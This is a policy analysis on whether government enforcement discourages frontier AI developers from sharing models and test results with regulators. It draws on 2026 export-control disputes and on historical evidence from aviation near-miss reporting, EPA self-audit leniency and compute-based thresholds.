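In an internet forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, Arel (2026) suggested that the government was arguably punishing Anthropic for warning it about the dangers of its models. Arel called the post "low-confidence shower thoughts" and claimed no expertise in AI governance, but an administration official's complaint gives the idea some support. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the official said Anthropic had known that a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had disclosed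 this risk itself at launch, when it said that probably nobody could rule out jailbreaks. Another developer might conclude that officials could later use an admitted weakness against it.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) drew the broader lesson that the government can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning. The think tank wants Congress to legislate, so it has reason to stress how unpredictable the current arrangements are. Its lesson is also about releasing models, not testing them. A company that fears a sudden suspension might well want officials to examine its model before customers depend on it.

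### What lawyers tell developers

Erin Prest, a partner at the law firm McCarter & English, called sharing a model under Executive Order 14409 "a little bit of a gamble", according to the firm's *Erin Prest Discusses Tradeoffs of Trump's AI Cybersecurity Directive*. She said a developer might gain goodwill, help finding flaws and even ideas for marketing the model, but might also alert the government "to what the model is and how it works". She added that the benefits were less explicit than those under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, an older law on exchanging information about cyber threats.

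Morgan Lewis' *Trump’s AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing at Upside* (2026) quotes Alexander Hastings, a partner at the firm, who thought Trump's order could bring developers grant funding. The order tells agencies to help local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to frontier models. But Hastings did not say that developers would have to submit their own models for testing to benefit, and if they would not, the funding gives them no reason to share.

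When Ropes & Gray published *In Law360, Attorneys Examine Trump Administration AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the agencies had not yet written the classified benchmarks or the rules for prerelease access. The article says these terms would help determine whether the order remained collaborative or began to set compliance expectations for the industry.

*License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, warned that developers faced a larger risk if they didn't take part, because of the threat of last-minute export controls. It also suggested that companies facing such controls might get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. This advice rests largely on the experience of Anthropic, which HSF Kramer acknowledged had received the controls even after giving the government a preview of its model.

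These firms all sell advice on uncertain rules, so they have a reason to emphasise risk in either direction. Their comments are still useful because they show what a developer's own lawyers are likely to raise. For example, Prest's worry about revealing how a model works is unrelated to penalties, so a promise not to enforce would not address it.

### Removing abilities or keeping quiet about them

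Some security specialists feared that the restrictions would lead companies to strip out abilities that defenders use to find and fix flaws, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. Many of the signatories' organisations could use such models, so they had a direct interest in regaining access.

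Anthropic's fix was a small step in the direction they feared, since its new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. A developer that weakens its models in this way could keep sharing them as before, because testers would have less to find, but defenders would have weaker models to work with.

Others thought developers would keep the abilities but stop talking about them. A reader of *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that "the winning move is now to stay under the radar" and expected companies to develop models silently until a new administration took office. An anonymous comment is poor evidence of what companies intend, but the incentive it describes is real. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, argued that Anthropic had added to public anxiety by first claiming that Mythos was too dangerous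 to release. They wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a court brief against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so they had no obvious motive to blame the company. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, added that sudden restrictions damage companies' brands in ways that will be hard to repair. A company that accepts both points has good reason to avoid warning the public about its models.

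The largest developers have not behaved this way so far. OpenAI publicised Astra's "critical" cyber rating, and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced their cryptographic findings. Both companies also market their models by what they can do, so they would lose sales by staying silent about hacking ability. They would lose less by staying silent about a dangerous ability that no customer pays for, such as help with biological weapons.

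### Officials who say Anthropic should have engaged more

Administration officials blamed the June controls on too little cooperation from Anthropic. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). According to the article, officials at the White House, Treasury and Commerce Department felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. Another official told Axios that some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now felt betrayed: "They screwed us." These officials were defending a disputed order and needed other developers to keep submitting models.

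If they are right, a developer can reduce its risk of a severe restriction by cooperating more, and the chilling effect should be weak. But Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, according to Axios. A source close to the company told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

Outsiders cannot settle this, so other developers cannot tell how much engagement would have been enough. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Such a standard rewards frequent contact and deference, and makes it dangerous to tell officials that they have misunderstood a technical finding, as Anthropic believed it was doing on 12 June.

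### Conner's argument that the scheme is a licence in practice

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary scheme has become a licensing system. The center published his full argument in August, and he returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Conner bases his case on the contrast between the order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement and what followed: the June controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which Altman announced as "bad news", and the unpublished framework. He also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," he wrote. He sees the June controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

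Conner's employer opposes the Trump administration on most things and wants Congress to limit the president's power over AI. He nevertheless accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

Officials' statements support him. One complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, although a company cannot breach a voluntary scheme by staying out of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick's wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model did need an export licence at the time. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence, because the company waited even though no public legal order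 required it to.

Dean Ball, a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, also called the scheme involuntary licensing in his June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. He thought it worse than ordinary licensing in one respect, because not even the administration knew what a company had to do to pass. He therefore predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. But they lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later and cleared GPT-5.6 the following week, before the framework was complete. Ball also pointed out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so even a short delay is a serious loss.

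Developers may also feel unable to refuse even when no one threatens them. The newsletter *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* pointed out that the benchmark is classified, so a company has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the trusted partners who get models early, so taking part could bring a commercial advantage. The newsletter cited a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that American laboratories would probably join, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

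If developers cannot realistically refuse, fear of enforcement cannot stop them from submitting models, but it can still affect what they submit. With the figures in the first row of the earlier table, a penalty of more than $50 million for refusing would make full sharing better for the developer than withholding. But a shallow test would still cost the developer $55 million less on average than full sharing, so the developer would choose the shallow test.

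Officials who control a model's launch can also withhold approval until the company supplies its internal results or a version of the model without safeguards. This works only if they can recognise an incomplete submission, and it gives them no leverage over a model that the company never plans to release. Under de facto licensing, all developers could therefore take part in testing while the government learns less about the models they keep for their own use.

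### People who want the state to have firmer powers

Several critics of the June order still want the government to be able to restrict models. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that export restrictions might sometimes be warranted but needed clear rules and consistent standards. He called on Congress to pass a framework for testing and approving frontier models. He also accused the administration of hostility towards Anthropic, so his statement supported his party's criticism of the administration as well as his call for a law.

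Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI regulation, set out conditions for any federal law in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. It argued that even if private evaluators do the checking, the government "must always retain the authority to act" when those evaluators fail. On this view, a promise never to act on test results would protect the sharing of models but defeat much of its purpose.

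Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, a research institute on AI law, said after a run of incidents with AI agents that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory incident reports and a power to investigate. If voluntary reports already leave out much of what officials need, the government has less to lose by discouraging them. But this argument is weaker for access to models, because UK AISI's tests in July uncovered behaviour that Anthropic had not reported beforehand.

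Anthropic also supports a power to restrict models. In its protest of 12 June, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 30 June, it was asking for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would suit Anthropic, which had just faced controls that its rivals had not. But according to HSF Kramer, its chief executive had called for regulation to block unsafe models before Fable 5 came out, so its position was not simply a response to the order.

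### Statements made during a negotiation

Most of these people were trying to influence the rules when they spoke. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to predict that enforcement will discourage others from sharing models, whether or not they believe it, and companies waiting for permission to sell have a reason to promise cooperation. On 12 June Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic was promising officials more access, though it still considered the jailbreak minor. Neither statement shows what the company would do with a model it expected to do badly in testing.

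Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Ball was about to join a company that the restrictions had hurt, yet he called the administration's security concerns legitimate. Promises that require the speaker to give something up are also more informative than predictions, although a company may make them only because it is under pressure.

Most of the people who predicted a chilling effect don't decide what developers share, and most of them spoke within weeks of the June controls. Their statements suggest reasons a developer might withhold a model, such as the risk of losing secrets or sales or an unpredictable regulator, but don't show how often those reasons outweigh the benefits of testing.

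### A study of what AI vendors tell local governments

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines disclosure by companies outside the frontier AI industry. It focuses on the AI FactSheet, a form that American state and local governments ask companies selling them AI systems to fill in. The form has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data and performance. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed forms from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantive disclosure).

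Vendors were most open about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a figure.

In the interviews, vendors said that legal and competitive risks limited what they wrote. They worried about intellectual property and about public-records laws, which let anyone request documents that a government holds. One said "Everything's FOIAed," referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and explained that a competitor could end up with a form. Another would leave out the company's methods because "that's our edge". These worries were greatest at small firms with little legal support.

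These vendors mainly feared rivals, not regulators. Some also could not answer because they had built their products on other companies' models and did not know how those models had been trained. Vendors therefore often disclosed selectively, even where they described little threat of enforcement. Some of the reluctance to share at frontier developers that people blame on enforcement would probably exist without it, and strict confidentiality might reduce it more than a promise of leniency would.

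The comparison is limited because the vendors interviewed had at most 200 staff and were filling in a sales document that other companies might read. CAISI's evaluators can also run a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of how it performs. They depend more on the developer for internal test results and details of its safeguards, so the study is a better guide to how a company might handle that information.

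The relationship between vendor and agency may matter too. In one interview, a privacy specialist at a city agency recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could, though imperfectly, because it felt safe and knew that the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". This is one official's impression of one company. Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless urged policymakers to think critically before basing enforcement on what vendors disclose about themselves, whether voluntarily or under compulsion. They offered this wider warning as a hypothesis, since they had not compared vendors that faced penalties with vendors that did not. They recommended combining disclosure forms with independent audits and testing.

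## Evidence from aviation, environmental and other reporting schemes

In 1976 the US government began asking pilots to report safety problems to NASA, the space agency, instead of to the agency that licensed them. The reporting scheme had attracted few reports, if any, but it received 1,464 in its first three months under NASA. Aviation regulators have changed the consequences of reporting several times since the 1950s, and economists and criminologists have studied similar arrangements in environmental law. The evidence suggests that fear of enforcement can suppress disclosure, but that some kinds of enforcement may increase it.

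### Immunity for near misses in the air

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American civil aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. When two aircraft nearly collide in midair, often only the crews notice, and one of them may have broken a rule. A pilot who reports the incident may therefore give the FAA evidence against himself or a colleague.

Regulators recognised early that fear of punishment could discourage reporting. According to an official chronology quoted in Brown's (2008) blog post *FAA History Lesson*, some airlines tried anonymous reporting schemes, but these failed because pilots feared federal discipline. In the 1950s the Civil Aeronautics Board, an earlier regulator, granted immunity to those who reported near misses, but kept the right to act on information from other sources. The board ended the scheme after about three years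 because, according to the FAA notice announcing the decision, further statistics would be "merely repetitious of existing data".

The FAA kept asking for voluntary reports, but by late 1967 it believed it was missing many. In *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and air traffic controllers, it wrote that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement, and that some reports contained little useful information. The FAA had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much its own enforcement discouraged reporting, so this is better evidence than the same complaint from a pilots' union would be.

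From 1 January 1968, the FAA promised to take no action, "remedial or disciplinary", against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. On written request, it would also withhold the report and the names from the public.

The FAA had planned to run the study for one year. In December 1968, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called reporting under the policy "successful" and extended the immunity for another year. A 1969 circular of the same title extended it again, to the end of 1971, so the agency could measure the effects of changes it had made in response to the study. Neither circular gives a count of reports to support the agency's judgement that reporting was successful.

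The immunity expired on 31 December 1971. According to the chronology entries in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency decided that later data had confirmed the 1968 findings and that it no longer needed the policy. It continued to ask for reports, and in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) it said it intended to respond with corrective action "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature", but it no longer granted immunity.

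Eisenbraun (1980), in a law journal article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, wrote that reports then "fell dramatically" and that the FAA abandoned the system because it received so few. He gave no yearly counts to support this, so it is not strong evidence of a chilling effect. He relied on 1979 testimony to Congress from aviation groups that were fighting to keep a later grant of immunity. He also wrote that the earlier immunity ended about a year into the programme, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four years. A fall in reports is plausible, but its size is unknown.

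Even official counts from this period call for caution. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the FAA cited falling numbers of near-miss reports as a sign that flying was still safe after the government dismissed three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the agency's database. The FAA then raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589, although no more pilots had come forward.

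In May 1971 a British minister, Anthony Grant, told Parliament there was "no evidence" that fear of discipline deterred pilots from reporting near misses, according to Hansard (1971), the official record. Norman Tebbit, the member of Parliament who had asked him to try a period of immunity, replied that air traffic controllers had told him the opposite, but neither man offered figures.

Immunity also did not make the reports representative. The FAA's study found that most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 had happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 midair collisions had happened in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Near misses and collisions may have different causes, but pilots at busy airports may also have been more likely to notice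 or report a near miss. A regulator that relied on their reports would have focused on airspace where fewer of the collisions happened.

### Why the reports went to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to General Aviation News (2012), United Airlines had earlier issued a cautionary notice to its own pilots but had no way to share it with pilots at other airlines. The FAA responded to the crash with the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which opened on 1 May 1975 and covered all kinds of unsafe conditions.

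The programme gave immunity from discipline to pilots and controllers who reported promptly. The immunity did not cover accidents, criminal offences, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the FAA could still take any corrective action that safety required. The main pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential.

Linda Connell, who later directed the programme's successor, told General Aviation News that pilots and controllers did not submit a single report. She said pilots were not going to admit their mistakes to the FAA because it could take away their licences. According to Eisenbraun, aviation groups that had helped with the near-miss study also distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out some of the data they provided. As far as anyone has said, the agency had kept its promise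 of immunity.

The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, to act as an "honest broker". An April 1976 agreement turned the programme into the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA says that it still pays for the system and that NASA runs it.

In its early years, as Eisenbraun described it, a report went through these steps:

1. The pilot or controller sent NASA a form with a detachable strip carrying his or her name.
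2. A lawyer or pilot working for NASA checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. If so, NASA forwarded it, with the name, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board and sent the FAA a copy. NASA did not check for breaches of FAA rules.
3. An analyst telephoned the reporter if the report was unclear. About 16% of reports needed a call.
4. NASA returned the strip as proof of filing and removed anything else that could identify the reporter, aiming to finish within 72 hours.
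5. NASA entered the anonymous version in its database and destroyed the original after 45 days.

The original agreement also protected everyone involved in a reported incident, not only the person who reported it. Once the FAA learned that someone had filed on time, it dropped its disciplinary case. The FAA could still punish reckless or grossly negligent flying using evidence it had obtained independently. By 1979 NASA had received more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

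According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1,407 of the 1,464 reports in the first quarter contained information relevant to safety. Reports soon exceeded 5,000 a year, though the designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* later put the number at 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots.

The change of 1975–76 is the closest aviation has come to a test of whether it matters who collects the reports. The same people could report the same kinds of incident, with immunity, before and after the change. The test was not clean, because the FAA also negotiated with the main aviation organisations, which agreed to recommend the new system to their members after airlines' names and aircraft models had been removed from the database. The number of reports before the change is also uncertain. Testimony that Eisenbraun cited put the increase at about tenfold, which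 is impossible if the starting figure was zero. The increase was large on either account, and it is hard to see how the promise of immunity could explain it, since that promise had already failed before the change.

Some of the reports described dangers that the FAA would have had difficulty finding otherwise. On a dark night near Las Vegas, air traffic control guided a pilot towards the airport and let him descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. There had been no accident to prompt an investigation, but his was the second such report from the area. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

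### What immunity cost the FAA

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the immunity and keep only the anonymity. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had been unable to take another 116 because of immunity. On those figures, immunity had blocked about a quarter of the actions the FAA could otherwise have taken. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

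Bond also questioned how much the FAA had learned in exchange. His regional directors unanimously told him that the ASRS had provided no significant new data. They had reason to play down a rival source of information that sometimes embarrassed the agency, but their answer still suggests that the scheme should not be judged by the number of reports. If pilots filed mainly to protect themselves, many reports may have described incidents the FAA already knew about.

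Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed how much immunity had hampered enforcement. He found that about 28% of the abandoned cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, and that in about another 40% the FAA's own equipment or procedures were deficient. Immunity might have protected someone who was clearly at fault in the remaining third or so. The system's managers also examined about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

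Under the resulting compromise, from 1979 only the person who filed a report could escape punishment. They had to prove that they had filed within ten days and have no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could still complete its investigation and record a violation, but it would not impose a fine or suspend their licence. This safe harbour was much narrower than the previous one. A new regulation also set a use limit, which barred the FAA from using the reports themselves in disciplinary cases, except reports about crimes or accidents.

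The ASRS grew to several times its 1979 size, although opponents had warned that reporting would suffer. Pilots still have only limited protection. According to Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and a pilot can avoid a penalty this way only once every five years.

| Period | Who received reports | Protection | Evidence on reporting |
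|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 (near misses only) | FAA | Immunity for everyone involved | FAA called it "successful" |
| From 1972 (near misses only) | FAA | A promise of non-disciplinary action | "Fell dramatically", according to later testimony |
| 1975–76 | FAA | Immunity, with exclusions | None, according to Connell |
| 1976–79 | NASA | Anonymity, and immunity for everyone involved | 1,464 in the first quarter, then more than 5,000 a year |
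| After 1979 | NASA | Anonymity, and no penalty for the person reporting, under conditions | Later 32,000 a year |

The growth in reports after 1979, despite the narrower immunity, suggests that pilots will report to a body they trust even if they remain open to punishment based on other evidence. It does not rule out a deterrent effect, because air traffic increased and more people heard of the system. The new rule could also have raised the number of reports, as Eisenbraun expected, because each crew member now had to file to gain protection.

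### When a computer reported the errors

A different change in the 1980s showed how much voluntary reporting can miss. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a breach is called an "operational error". Controllers had some discretion over which errors to report. Then the FAA installed a program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", that automatically recorded violations at the centres handling aircraft en route between airports.

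According to FAA records used in Oster and Zorn's *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (1989), total reported errors rose from 723 in 1983 to 1,888 in 1984. Errors reported at the en route centres rose from 429 to 1,497, a factor of about three and a half. At the airport facilities, where controllers still filed the reports themselves, they rose by about a third, from 292 to 388. Air traffic grew by about 8% that year.

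The comparison is persuasive because both groups worked for the same agency and only one had the program. But it reflects more than fear, because some controllers had probably not noticed small violations or had thought them too trivial to report. In 1985, the first year with data on severity, about 85% of the 992 en route errors were minor and only three were major. Oster and Zorn thought the initial increase was probably mostly minor errors too, but could not confirm this without earlier data.

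The program also led controllers to keep aircraft much further apart than the rules required, until better software in 1986 showed them exactly where the limit was. Automatic detection gave the FAA more complete data but wasted some airspace.

### Companies that confess to environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made companies a similar offer in 1995. Its Audit Policy waives or reduces civil penalties for violations that a company finds through a documented self-audit, discloses voluntarily, and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). The reduction applies to the punitive part of a fine, which is separate from the part meant to recover what the company gained by delaying or avoiding the cost of compliance.

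Unlike the FAA with near misses, the EPA can often find violations without the company's help, by inspecting its plants and records. It can therefore threaten enforcement while offering leniency. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) analyzed comprehensive data on disclosures under the policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

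This finding is the main empirical challenge to a simple version of the chilling-effect argument. It fits the theory that a higher chance of detection makes self-reporting more attractive. But the study did not assign inspections at random. Regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect, which may also have more to disclose. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but rarely remove it.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) came to the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations were discovered in the same period. It suggested that regulators could do relatively little to encourage companies to police themselves.

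The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. The second group consisted of known violators, who had probably been inspected more often than a typical company because inspections are one of the main ways regulators find violations. If disclosing companies had also been inspected more often than usual, the two groups could look alike even if inspections did encourage disclosure. The study is better evidence on which violators disclose than on whether inspections make companies in general more likely to disclose. Short and Toffel's result seems more relevant to a regulator deciding how much to inspect, but a single observational study is not enough to show how large the effect is.

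The studies of the Audit Policy are more consistent about what companies disclose. The 2006 study found that companies used the policy more for failures to file required reports than for more serious violations of emissions limits or permits, and that large companies used it more than small ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) also concluded that companies tended not to report significant violations. The EPA thus received many disclosures, but they were a poor guide to where the worst pollution was.

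Pfaff and Sanchirico connected this to the cost of looking for problems. To comply at its Texas plants, the oil company Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for possible leaks, which produced at least 4 million measurements. A company finds such leaks only by looking for them. But investigating creates evidence, which may make a regulator more likely to find the problem, or the company may at least think so. A discount on the fine may not make the search worthwhile. This is the reluctance to test that economic theory predicts, and it arises in a field where serious violations can cause lasting harm.

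Disclosure is also more valuable if it leads a company to behave better. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether voluntary disclosure is a sign that a company polices itself effectively. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reported Short's finding that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better afterwards under certain conditions. A commitment alone does not guarantee improvement, which matters for officials who want to reward disclosure with fewer inspections.

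### Secrets that nobody else can report

The chance that the authorities would have found out anyway helps reconcile the aviation and environmental results. A pilot who was the only person to notice a near miss risks little by staying silent, so even a small risk of punishment discourages reporting. Protection from punishment can change this, but more inspectors at the airport would not. The manager of a factory with a leaking valve, by contrast, knows that an inspector may visit next month. If reporting the leak brings a smaller fine, an inspection at a neighbouring plant may persuade the manager to report it before the inspector arrives.

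Competition law uses a third source of pressure, the risk of betrayal. Companies in a cartel agree on prices in secret, so outsiders can rarely see the agreement. Authorities offer immunity or a large reduction in penalties to the first member that confesses. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first, so the offer can raise the chance of detection without inspections. The same pressure might apply to a two-person flight crew, but not to a pilot flying alone.

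These tendencies have exceptions. Pilots have used the ASRS to report incidents that others witnessed, and the FAA's 1975 offer of immunity apparently failed to produce reports because pilots did not trust the agency. The pattern also does not predict how serious the additional reports will be. The snitch patch and the Audit Policy both revealed large numbers of minor violations.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

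The present American arrangements for testing AI models resemble the 1975 programme in that developers hand their models to CAISI, a branch of the department that can restrict them. Experience in aviation suggests that this could discourage candour even if officials promised not to act on what they learned. It also suggests that officials can lose trust without breaking such a promise, for example by using information in ways that those who supplied it consider unfair.

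Developers have nevertheless kept sharing models with governments since the June 2026 restrictions, whereas pilots apparently sent the FAA nothing, probably because developers get more in return. A pilot who filed a report in 1975 gained protection from a punishment that might never have come, while a developer gains expert testing, credibility and a better relationship with officials who can delay its next launch. The aviation figures are therefore no guide to how many developers would stop taking part. They may be a better guide to what participating developers volunteer, since an engineer's private worry about a model is much like a pilot's unseen mistake.

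The anonymity NASA gave pilots would be very hard to give AI developers. A report of a missed altitude near Las Vegas could have come from almost any of many thousands of American pilots. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so an official who read that an unnamed model had found a new way into a hospital's network could probably guess the developer from the model's abilities and the date. NASA removed even the aircraft model from its records, but removing the corresponding details about an AI model would leave little useful information in an evaluator's report.

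Immunity would also protect a developer less than it protected a pilot. The FAA could forgive a pilot for descending too low and still correct the faulty procedure he had followed, without harming him. For an AI developer, the correction is usually the expensive part. Anthropic's losses in June came from taking its models offline, and a promise not to fine the company would not have prevented them. Even the 1975 programme left the FAA free to take corrective action. The 1968 immunity ruled out "remedial" measures against the people involved, but the agency could still change its rules for everyone, and the immunity covered events that were already over. A developer, by contrast, submits a product that it has yet to sell and whose dangers lie mostly in the future.

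The reporting schemes are also designed for violations. A company that uses the Audit Policy has broken environmental law, and a pilot who seeks immunity has usually broken an aviation rule or fears that he has. Leniency for violators who report themselves offers little to the developer of a safe and lawful model. However, government testers who run the model themselves depend less on the developer's honesty than NASA depended on the pilot's, at least for the abilities they know how to test.

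Once a model is public, officials, customers and rivals can all probe it, so its developer is in much the same position as the factory manager. Short and Toffel's finding suggests that more examination of released models could lead developers to report flaws sooner, provided that those who report are treated better than those who wait. Anthropic's experience in June showed little sign of such better treatment. A model kept for a company's own use is more like the near miss that only the crew saw. Closer examination of public models would not reveal it, and enforcement without some protection for disclosure would probably encourage developers to stay silent.

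Developers also have to consider that testers, cloud providers, early customers or employees may report on their models to the government, as Amazon did when it reported to the White House about Fable 5. Silence is therefore riskier for a developer than for a pilot flying alone, although a developer can respond by showing its models to fewer people.

The most troubling parallel is with the EPA, to which companies tended to report minor violations. If AI developers behave in the same way, they will readily disclose incomplete documentation and minor jailbreaks but be slower to mention a result that could stop a launch. Government testers could then report good cooperation and a growing number of findings while missing the most important ones. Companies do disclose some serious problems, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, but reporting those did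 not involve admitting that a product was unsafe.

There is still little direct research on this question for AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on case studies of seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. The paper warned that overly strict requirements might deter developers from joining a voluntary scheme for selling AI to the federal government. It expected a compulsory scheme to achieve wider compliance but cost the industry more. These judgements from case studies concern standards for protecting models from theft and misuse, not what a developer tells officials about a dangerous model.

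Even where a scheme protects people well, fear of punishment may not be the only thing that keeps them from reporting. Eisenbraun noted that participation in the ASRS was narrower than its designers wanted, particularly among private pilots. He thought some might still fear incriminating themselves, but considered it more likely that they expected reports of problems to lead to more regulation. AI developers have the same reason to hold back, and more to lose from new rules than a private pilot does. Even if a government kept a promise never to punish a company for a test result, the company might still hesitate to supply evidence for a stricter law.

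## Thresholds that do not depend on what a company discloses

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not publicly name a threshold that marked the model as riskier than comparable ones, as Recorded Future's *The Shift* pointed out. Other developers could not tell which models might also be restricted, or whether showing a model to officials would make a restriction more likely. If rules instead applied at a threshold that officials could check for themselves, a developer would gain less by withholding a model, because the rules would cover it anyway.

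An independent trigger determines when rules apply, using a test the government can check without relying on the developer's voluntary disclosure. Its independence depends on who takes the measurement, where the data come from, and whether a developer can avoid the trigger by staying silent. In the table, a design scores two points where the developer has little control, one where it has some, and none where it has nearly full control.

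| Design | Who measures | Source of the data | Can silence avoid it? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as the EU applies it | The developer (0) | The developer's records, which officials could compare with cloud and chip records (1) | Sometimes; silence is unlawful but hard to detect (1) | 2 |
| Company revenue | The developer, usually with outside auditors (1) | Accounts and tax returns (1) | Rarely (2) | 4 |
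| US benchmark before release | The government (2) | A model that the developer supplies (0) | Yes (0) | 2 |
| Tests of released models | The government (2) | Public access, though the developer controls what it serves (1) | Only by not releasing the model (1) | 4 |
| EU designation | The European Commission (2) | Public facts, expert advice and the developer's answers (1) | Only while officials don't know of the model (1) | 4 |
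| Third-party reports | Customers, researchers or employees (2) | Their own use of the model or inside knowledge (2) | Sometimes, by limiting who has access (1) | 5 |

The scores are judgements about each threshold's independence from company disclosure, not its accuracy. Revenue scores well, for example, but doesn't measure what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that every threshold gets some cases wrong because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold puts each company or model on one side of a line. Regulators have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure.

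### Counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. Regulators count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the format that computers use for decimals. For most large language models, a good approximation is

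training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

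This is about seven times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and may pose a systemic risk. It is below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's 2025 frontier AI law. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of the four would ban the example model, and the other two would require licensing or monitoring.

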